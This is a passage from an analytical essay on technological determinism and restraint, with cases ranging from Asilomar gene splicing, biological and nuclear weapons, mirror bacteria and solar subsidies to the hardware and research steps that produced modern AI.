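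Barnett and colleagues call human cloning an apparently genuine counterexample. But they argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They also discount nuclear power as a counterexample because coal, oil, gas and dams can replace it.

Drago objects that they have narrowed their claim without saying so. They begin by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but later say this only of technologies that offer a decisive advantage. Drago also thinks the narrower claim is impossible to disprove, because any technology that people do not develop can be said to have lacked a decisive advantage. Drago's main example of people steering technology is renewable energy, which governments subsidized before it could compete with fossil fuels.

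The charge of circularity is partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues give no way to measure an advantage before knowing what happened. But their argument about cloning isn't circular, because a cloned child takes as long as any other to grow up. They could make the rest testable by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be. If serious rivals then went on refusing a technology that met that standard for a long time, that would be evidence against the argument.

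Drago also points out that Mechanize's essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, though people who are sure of an outcome should not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This is a good reason to read the essay with some suspicion, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a company can believe that automation is coming anyway and still want to profit by being first.

### How competition could override choice

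"Technological determinism" covers several different claims, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to separate in 2015. Some concern how far technology shapes society, and others how far it develops independently of anyone's intentions. Someone might believe, for example, that the printing press transformed religion but that people could easily have designed it differently. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller accepts the label "technodeterminist" in the social sense, and thinks the way an economy produces things is a good guide to what its society will be like. The historian Thomas Hughes took an intermediate position. He thought that people could shape a large system such as an electricity grid while it was young, but that it gained "momentum" as it grew.

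Dafoe also described how technology might follow a predictable path even if everyone chooses freely. Suppose one country adopts a new technology and grows by 3 per cent a year, while an equally rich neighbour refuses it and grows by 1 per cent. After 50 years the first country's economy is about 2.7 times as large as the second's, and it can afford a much bigger army. The neighbour can either copy the technology or risk conquest or dependence, and the technology spreads either way. Nobody has to plan or want this outcome, because competition removes the choices that leave a country or company too weak to survive.

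Japan came close to this situation in the nineteenth century. Its rulers had kept out most foreign trade since the 1630s, and no foreign power had seriously challenged the policy. In 1853 an American squadron with steam warships arrived to demand access. The government fell within fifteen years, and its successors imported railways, telegraphs and modern weapons as fast as they could.

The mechanism also explains why restraint can fail even if most people favour it. If ten countries decide independently and each is 90 per cent likely to refuse a technology, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. With thirty countries it is 4 per cent. But a treaty that lets countries check on each other can make each refusal depend on the others, which removes much of the danger of falling behind.

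Competition therefore varies in strength. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when rivalry between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. They also note that states get most of their technology from abroad, so the argument is more about how quickly inventions spread than about which ones people make.

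Competition favours whatever helps a country or company win, which may leave people worse off, as in an arms race. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is inevitable, and also desirable because it could bring abundance and new cures. keller agrees that technology largely shapes society, but complains that they assert these benefits in a paragraph and a half without evidence.

### Bicycles and taxes

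Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a rival approach in 1984, known as the social construction of technology. They argued that historians cannot explain why a design won just by saying it worked best, because different groups disagree about what a machine is for. Their example was the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. When air-filled tyres were introduced in the late 1880s to reduce vibration, racing cyclists laughed at them until riders using them began to win races.

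Engineering also strongly influenced the outcome. On a high-wheeler the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a wheel 1.4 metres across moved the rider about 4.4 metres with each turn. With a chain that turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel half that size covers the same distance. Once good chains were available, riders could go just as fast without sitting so high above the road.

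But engineering alone did not determine the bicycle's design. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the world record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals while leaning back. The following year the sport's governing body barred recumbents from its races, and most racing bicycles have kept the upright design ever since. Dafoe argues that both sides in disputes over whether technology follows a fixed path may be right, at different scales. Someone who studies one product over twenty years will see people arguing and choosing, but many of the same machines appear everywhere in a comparison of whole societies over centuries.

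The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with who makes the choices. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argue that laws, institutions and the balance of power decide whether companies develop machines that replace workers or machines that make workers more productive. Taxes, for example, can lead a company to replace a worker with a machine. Before tax, a worker might cost $90,000 a year and a machine that does the same job $100,000. A 25 per cent tax on wages and a 5 per cent tax on machines would raise the cost of the worker to $112,500 and the machine to $105,000, so the company would buy the machine.

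Barnett and colleagues call economic incentives "unavoidable", whereas Acemoglu and Johnson think that governments create many of them. The example supports Acemoglu and Johnson as long as the two options cost about the same. If the machine cost only $10,000, no ordinary tax would make much difference, and a country that banned it might lose business to other countries. Whether governments can steer automation therefore depends partly on how much cheaper the machines become and whether competing countries adopt similar rules.

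### Chance on the way to a fixed destination

Accidents do not settle whether technology follows a fixed path. Chance helped determine who discovered fission and in which month, but someone would probably have discovered it anyway. Lemley suggests that inventions made by only one person often came from an accident or a mistake, so other people may have been less likely to come up with them. Clancy has a similar worry about ideas that look important only in hindsight, because few people are working on them. Potter found that multiple invention was common even in a sample that included some such ideas, but calls this weak evidence.

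The fact that several people invented something independently does not settle whether technology follows a fixed path. Two people may invent competing machines in the same year, and a small early advantage may then lock in one of the designs. The answer depends on whether the effects of a chance event fade or grow. A ball dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it lands, while a ball dropped on a ridge may roll down either side. Fission seems to be like the bowl, and keyboard layouts seem more like the ridge. We can't rerun history to test which one AI resembles.

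Even if a technology is certain to arrive, its arrival date may not be fixed. If the chance of somebody inventing it is 10 per cent a year, the average wait is 10 years; at 2 per cent, it is 50. An extra 40 years is long enough to write laws and test safeguards, but also for many people to die of diseases that the technology might have cured. Delay therefore matters more than Barnett and colleagues suggest when they treat it as a minor exception to their argument.

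## Cases of deliberate restraint and redirection

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter asking biologists worldwide to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. The signers included Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the group, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique the year before. Biologists stopped the experiments even though the signers had no power to enforce the request and the work was cheap and could have made a young researcher famous. Their pause is the best-known case of restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could pursue.

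### Gene splicing and Asilomar

Biologists had found enzymes that cut DNA at particular places and leave "sticky" ends, which join to other DNA cut the same way. They could splice a gene from one species into a small ring of DNA, put the ring into a bacterium, and let the bacterium copy the gene as it multiplied. They generally used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, so a bacterium carrying a toxin gene or a tumour virus gene might infect people if it escaped.

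The letter named two kinds of experiment to put off. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Other gene splicing could continue. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that many scientists doubted the danger but that everyone observed the moratorium.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They had almost no data on the risks. Berg and four other organisers set out the result in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Most experiments could go ahead, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk:

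| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, low air pressure so that air flows into the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

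Splicing in DNA from a frog was usually low-risk, but DNA from a monkey called for moderate precautions because it was more likely to hide a virus that could infect people. Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, traces how the agency then loosened them. It issued a less strict version in December 1978. In January 1980 it relaxed the precautions for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that biologists used in about 80 per cent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. That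 year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The agency's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a milder version that was still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but Congress passed none of them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH could enforce its guidelines without a law because researchers depended on its funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without permission. NIH imposed penalties on his existing grants and made new ones harder for him to get for three years.

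Biologists have since done hundreds of millions of gene-splicing experiments, and Berg knows of no documented harm to public health. The scientists who called the danger imaginary in 1975 seem to have been right, though nobody could have known it then. In the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the caution delayed the research by two or three years at most. The biologists changed when and how people did gene splicing, but they never meant to prevent it.

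Critics object more to what the meeting left out. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who sees the meeting as a political event meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary safety controls. Wright argues that this purpose required the organisers to leave out the most fundamental questions, about future military, industrial and medical uses. Berg answers that such uses were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to deal with the experiments people were about to do. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises an argument by Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor there, that the meeting encouraged the belief that only scientific experts should guide the rules. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually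 bred distrust. The distrust is real, but it is hard to show how much of it came from Asilomar. The narrow agenda is easier to document. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add a ban on using gene splicing for biological weapons, because an international treaty already covered it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Governments that join it promise never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. They may keep them for vaccines and other peaceful work, so whether a flask of anthrax is legal depends on what its owners intend. The treaty has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

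The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so the treaty deserves little credit for the decision. President Richard Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists used the new genetics to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, something Berg's group had asked biologists not to do.

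In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. In the early 1990s the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. On the same day, most had been living or working in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By the time of Meselson's visit, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed.

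Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting abandoned American sites in 1991. Inspections might have corrected this belief much earlier and made it harder for the Soviet Union to cheat.

The biologists at Asilomar had an easier problem because a colleague who broke the rules would probably have been found out. Unlike scientists in a military programme with its own secret laboratories, they worked in universities, published their results and applied to the same few agencies for money.

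### Mirror bacteria

Michigan Public (2025) reports that some 300 people attended a fiftieth-anniversary meeting on Asilomar in February 2025. One was Kate Adamala, a biologist who had just joined a call for a new moratorium, this time on "mirror life".

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things make their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules and be able to reproduce.

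A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food, because many nutrients would have the wrong shape for it. But for the same reason, the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. Immune systems also recognise invaders largely by shape. If the bacterium escaped, people, animals and plants might have little defence against it, and most antibiotics would probably fail.

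Scientists described this danger in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists in Singapore, says that several of those who gave the warning had hoped to create such organisms until their own analysis persuaded them not to. They thought mirror organisms were at least ten years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to thirty years. According to *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, the scientists who gave the warning don't believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

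Institutions have responded quickly, given that no one has yet created a mirror organism. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to fund work aimed at creating one. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the United Nations called the risks "extraordinarily high" and, BBC Science Focus reports, found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. In July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The policy also covers other dangerous biology, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports complaints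 that its wider restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

No binding international ban exists, and a privately funded laboratory could ignore many of these rules. Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Mirror-image molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, which doctors give to some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. A ban on all mirror chemistry would rule out such drugs, while a ban on only the final organism might come too late. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, then working towards regulating the most important enabling technologies.

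The fears about mirror cells may be exaggerated, as the fears of 1974 were. Nobody can test the most serious ones without making a living mirror cell. But people would give up very little by refusing to make one, since chemists can produce the useful molecules without it. That makes restraint unusually easy here, at least until somebody finds a valuable use for the cell itself.

### Counting what nobody built

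A few famous cases can't show how often people hold back technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens that people delayed, dropped or never built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. A Soviet committee stopped an early computer network called OGAS. In England, people did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

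Maas's most impressive figure is his count of roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments began or considered. He says they abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. If his count includes all nine, about three-quarters of the governments (22 to 29) stopped.

Countries have stopped pursuing nuclear weapons for different reasons. Sweden did serious research for years but gave up in the 1960s, when a bomb looked expensive and many Swedes expected American help in a war. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop. Argentina and Brazil, which each feared the other's nuclear work, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's sites. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them as the Cold War ended.

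These cases are strong evidence against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that nobody gives up a decisive military advantage. The bomb clearly worked, and many of these countries could have built one. But several of them could rely on an ally's bombs, and a government that merely considered a programme gave up less than South Africa.

AI Impacts has looked at three civilian technologies. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the case studies, which Jeffrey Heninger researched:

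- Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have discouraged even small experiments.
- Italy banned nuclear power altogether, and in the United States, by Korzekwa's account, safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
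- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can show within weeks whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines were already in use.

Korzekwa thinks that social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially when regulations backed them up. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. A single respected scientist can weaken a norm. After the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

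Some of these figures should be treated with caution. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987. Regulation probably added to those expenses, but poor management did too. Korzekwa's main doubt is about who was tempted. A faster vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer could have collected only a little of that value, so the company may not have resisted much temptation.

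### Two opposite mistakes

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget technologies nobody built. Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, for example, but few besides specialists know about radioactive dust weapons. Even when people remember an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked and so overlook the decision to stop.

The opposite mistake is to count a technology as refused when it simply wasn't useful enough. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which the United States cancelled in 1961 after about fifteen years of work. Safety was one reason to stop, since a crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. But the aircraft also had little left to offer, because long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas also includes Project West Ford, a plan to bounce radio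 signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The United States did put the needles up in 1963, and they worked for a while, but communications satellites then made them unnecessary.

Two of the cultural explanations are doubtful as well. Maas writes that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But early batteries were heavy and took hours to charge, which would have made touring difficult regardless of buyers' attitudes. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. But the historian David Howell has shown that Japanese farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals, so the rulers controlled guns without getting rid of them.

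Nobody knows which mistake is larger. A longer list won't settle it, because the more obscure a project is, the harder it is to find out why it ended. Comparing governments is more useful, because if one stops and another with similar means carries on successfully, the technology must have been workable. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power both meet this standard. Italy, for example, shut its nuclear plants, while France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Teller's giant bomb doesn't meet it, because nobody tried to build one. This stricter standard would make Maas's list much shorter, but the list would still include some of the most powerful technologies of the twentieth century.

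### How solar power became cheap

Governments can also change a technology's path by helping a rival, which is called redirection. Solar power is the most successful recent example. According to Our World in Data, a solar panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after allowing for inflation. The price fell by about 20 per cent each time the total capacity ever installed doubled. If that rate is *r*, then after *n* doublings

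price = starting price × (1 − r)ⁿ

With *r* at 20 per cent, ten doublings leave the price at about 11 per cent of where it started.

Early solar panels were so expensive that few people bought them except to power satellites and remote equipment. The United States paid for research after the oil crisis of 1973, and Japan began subsidising panels on roofs in 1994. In 2000 Germany went much further by requiring electricity companies to buy solar power from anyone who produced it, for twenty years, at a fixed price that started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price. Households could work out in advance when their panels would pay for themselves, and manufacturers could borrow to build bigger factories because they expected customers.

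Electricity users paid for this through a surcharge, which also supported wind and other renewable power. The surcharge peaked in 2017 at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, over a fifth of a typical household's price. German companies kept little of the business it funded. Chinese manufacturers, helped by cheap loans, built enormous factories, and Q-Cells, a German firm that had been the world's largest maker of solar cells, went bankrupt in 2012.

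The steady fall in price does not prove that experience caused it. Suppose that installed capacity grew by 30 per cent a year while laboratory research cut the price by 10 per cent a year. Capacity would double about every 2.6 years, and the price would fall by 24 per cent per doubling, even if nobody in a factory learned anything. Falling prices also increase capacity, because cheaper panels attract more buyers.

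Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) tried to separate the causes of the fall in the cost of solar panels, which was about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. They calculated the cost of a panel from its efficiency, the price and amount of silicon, the size of the factory and other factors, then worked out how much each change had saved. Research, both public and private, was the largest cause over the whole period, and bigger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Learning by doing, in which workers and engineers improve a process by repeating it, contributed less. But companies did much of the research and built the factories because subsidies had created a market. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that expanded the market.

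Korzekwa points out that nuclear power also became cheaper with experience until about 1970. Then rules and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, which gave engineers fewer chances to improve them, and high costs discouraged further orders. The effects of restraint can therefore grow over time, just as the effects of a subsidy can.

### Prices and inventors

Economists have also tested whether prices change what people invent. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in eleven technologies that supply or save energy, such as solar panels and heat pumps. He compared their share of all patents with energy prices, allowing for how much useful earlier knowledge inventors could build on. A 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually increased energy patenting by about 3.5 per cent, and half of the effect came within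 about five years.

Many other things changed after the oil crises, so a study of one country can mistake a general trend for an effect of prices. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) partly avoids this problem by comparing car-industry firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. A firm that sells mostly in Europe, where fuel taxes are high, has more reason to work on electric cars than one that sells mostly in America. The paper estimates each firm's markets from where it had previously patented, and covers about 3,400 firms and individual inventors over two decades.

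When fuel cost 10 per cent more, firms patented about 10 per cent more in electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and about 6 per cent less in combustion engines. Firms also tended to keep inventing whatever they had invented before, the kind of path dependence Arthur described. This works against clean technology at first, because most firms' experience was in combustion engines, but could help it later. In the study's simulation, fuel prices had to rise by 40 per cent for the stock of clean inventions to overtake the stock of dirty ones within fifteen years.

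A patented invention may never reach a car that people can buy, and both studies deal with technologies that people already knew how to build in some form. They are good evidence that a tax can shift inventors from one known approach to another, but not that a government can bring about a breakthrough.

### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to create a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million.

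The project's leaders bet on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yui's grandmother. Harder questions can require trying a great many combinations of rules, so the engineers designed special machines in which hundreds of processors would search at the same time.

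The machines worked and were fast by the project's own measure, logical steps per second, but hardly anyone wanted them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly, thanks to the huge market for personal computers and workstations, that general-purpose machines could run the same kind of program at a much lower price. Faster logic also did little for speech or translation, because nobody could write down all the facts and rules that people use to understand a sentence. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

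The project did redirect other governments. Britain and the United States both started large programmes because they feared that Japan would dominate computing. The American one, the Strategic Computing Initiative, is on Maas's list of abandoned technologies because the Defense Department dropped the aim of building "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. It fits the list badly, since officials dropped that aim out of disappointment with the results, not fear of success.

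Germany and Japan each chose a technology to support, but Germany gave engineers much more freedom. It paid for solar electricity from any kind of panel, and several designs competed for the money. Japan's ministry chose a style of programming and the machine to run it before anyone knew whether either would be useful. The solar subsidies also built on a device that had worked since the 1950s, so the main task was to make it cheaper. Japan's Fifth Generation engineers met many of their technical targets but didn't solve the problem those targets were meant to solve.

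### What the cases have in common

The table compares attempts at restraint on the conditions people most often use to explain them, with the phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol as a reference case.

| Case | Who had to agree | Substitute | Could others check? | Military value | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | A small research field | Other experiments, weaker bacteria | Mostly | Unclear | None | Pause held, then research resumed |
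| Biological weapons | Every major power | Nuclear weapons, for some | Hardly at all | Disputed | Mostly hidden | Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Each government | An ally's protection, for some | Fairly well | Very high | Obvious | Most programmes stopped, nine countries kept theirs |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories, for now | Mirror molecules | Partly | Probably low | None | Nobody is known to be trying |
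| Geoengineering | Scientists and funders | Cutting emissions | Yes, if large | Low | None | Little testing |
| CFCs | A few producers | Yes | Yes | Very low | Clear after 1985 | Nearly ended |

No single condition explains why restraint succeeded or failed in these cases. Restraint is easier when few people are involved, but Szilard could not keep a handful of physics laboratories from publishing on fission. Military value makes restraint harder, yet most governments that considered a nuclear bomb never acquired one. Visible harm helped with CFCs, but the biologists of 1974 and 2024 acted before anyone had been hurt. They knew enough about the experiments to take the danger seriously, and they were the people who would otherwise have carried out the work.

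Restraint seems to depend most on whether people can get much of what they want in some other way, or can see that their rivals have stopped too. Nearly all the successful cases met at least one of these conditions. The Soviet Union had less need of biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, but nobody could check what it was doing, and it didn't trust the Americans. The cases are few and were chosen because somebody had written about them, so the pattern is only a reasonable guess.

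AI looks hard to restrain on several of these counts. Maas notes that people have found it easier to abandon technologies that take a long time to build and earn nothing along the way, whereas companies can sell each new AI model. Korzekwa adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is under construction, but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the danger, so it does some good even if a few countries refuse to cooperate. But limits that slow AI down may be inadequate if a single system could cause a catastrophe.

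A country can redirect technology without its rivals' consent, which is a great advantage over restraint. Germany made solar panels cheaper for everyone without needing a treaty. But a cheap alternative does not remove the older technology by itself. The world kept burning large amounts of coal and gas long after solar power became cheap, partly because the power stations already existed and partly because people also need electricity at night.

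## How AI came to take its present form

Twenty years after Japan's Fifth Generation project ended, three researchers in Toronto set off the present AI boom with a program trained on two chips made for video games. Several later steps were also unplanned, but more were deliberate.

| Step | What people were aiming at | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips, 1999 | Video games | Repurposed for AI |
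| ImageNet, 2009 | Better image recognition | Planned, against advice |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Better image recognition | Planned, on repurposed chips |
| Transformer, 2017 | Machine translation | Planned, then repurposed |
| Ever larger language models, from 2018 | More capable models | Planned, with some surprising results |
| Grokking, reported in 2022 | Experiments with arithmetic | Chance |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | A public demonstration | Planned release, unplanned popularity |

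### Chips for video games

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each requires a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. In training, a program works backwards through the network from its errors and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect those errors. This method, called backpropagation, requires many more multiplications of the same kind.

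An ordinary processor does its calculations in order, a few at a time. A video game has to colour millions of pixels many times a second, and it can calculate most of them independently of one another. Chipmakers therefore gave graphics chips hundreds of small processors that run at the same time, and the multiplications in a neural network divide among them just as well as pixels do.

Nvidia deliberately opened its graphics chips to other uses, but it did not have AI in mind. In 2006 it announced CUDA, a platform for running other kinds of program on the chips. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors disliked the cost, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's shares had fallen by 70 per cent, though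 the financial crisis must have contributed. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech. Hinton told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, which it refused to give him.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007. She had already collected 9,000 labelled pictures and found that image-recognition programs improved with more examples. She wanted ImageNet to include pictures of every common kind of object, which she estimated at about 22,000 categories. Most researchers were then trying to improve their programs rather than their data, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

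Li planned to pay students to check the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. The project might have ended there if she had not heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Its workers helped her team finish in about two years, with three people checking each of the 14 million pictures. Li presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, but only as a poster.

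To attract attention, she started a yearly competition with 1.4 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used an established statistical method and improved very little. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. It was allowed five guesses at each picture, and one of them was right 85 per cent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous winner.

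Yann LeCun had developed networks of AlexNet's type at Bell Laboratories some twenty years earlier, and banks used them to read cheques. A network he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in about six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, each with 512 small processors. Understanding AI estimates that the cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. If they were 200 times faster, the same training on one ordinary processor would have taken more than three years.

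### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available machines and software, rather than because they are better. Neural networks made little headway for decades, although different researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and the main parts of AlexNet's design existed by 1989. Engineers also built chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market these were too expensive to keep improving. In what Hooker calls a "hardware fluke", graphics chips that gamers had paid for turned out to suit neural networks.

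The fluke probably affected when neural networks succeeded more than whether they did. A rough estimate of the delay without it is

delay = doubling time × log₂(speed-up)

If graphics chips made training 100 times faster, and ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, ordinary processors would have needed about 13 years to catch up. If graphics chips made training only ten times faster, catching up would have taken under seven years.

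People could also have used many ordinary processors together. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. Hooker writes that another team did the same task a year later with two cores and four graphics chips. That team's own paper describes a set-up about three times as large, but this was still far less hardware than Google used. Google's experiment shows that a rich company could train a large network without graphics chips, and such a company could also have paid to develop specialised chips. By Hooker's figures a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, and Google spent $44 million to buy the small company that Hinton and the two students formed after AlexNet. A delay of five to ten years without graphics chips is a reasonable guess, though Hooker says it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

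Hardware alone was not enough, either. Logic programming lost even though engineers had designed the Fifth Generation machines especially for it.

Hooker worries more about ideas that are losing out today. Capsule networks, a design meant to better recognise objects seen from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. Researchers therefore have less reason to work on them, and chipmakers have less reason to support them, much as an early lead reinforces itself in Arthur's model. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the design behind today's language models, because chipmakers now optimise for them. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, for example by writing programs for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates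 a market for those chips.

### The transformer's change of use

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. They wanted to improve machine translation. The leading translation programs read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before, so most of a graphics chip sat idle. A transformer reads all the words of a sentence at once.

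It does this by giving every word a score for how relevant it is to each other word, and then turning the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of word *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all the words

Suppose that in "the cat slept because it was tired", ignoring the other words, the scores for "it" are 3 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "the". The weights are then about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the network's representation of "it" draws mostly on "cat". Training sets the numbers that produce the scores.

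Nothing in this method is specific to translation. In 2018 OpenAI and Google trained transformers on large collections of general text, and within a few years other researchers were using transformers to classify images and predict the shapes of proteins. This change of use was not a complete surprise, since the 2017 paper had ended with a plan to try images, audio and video.

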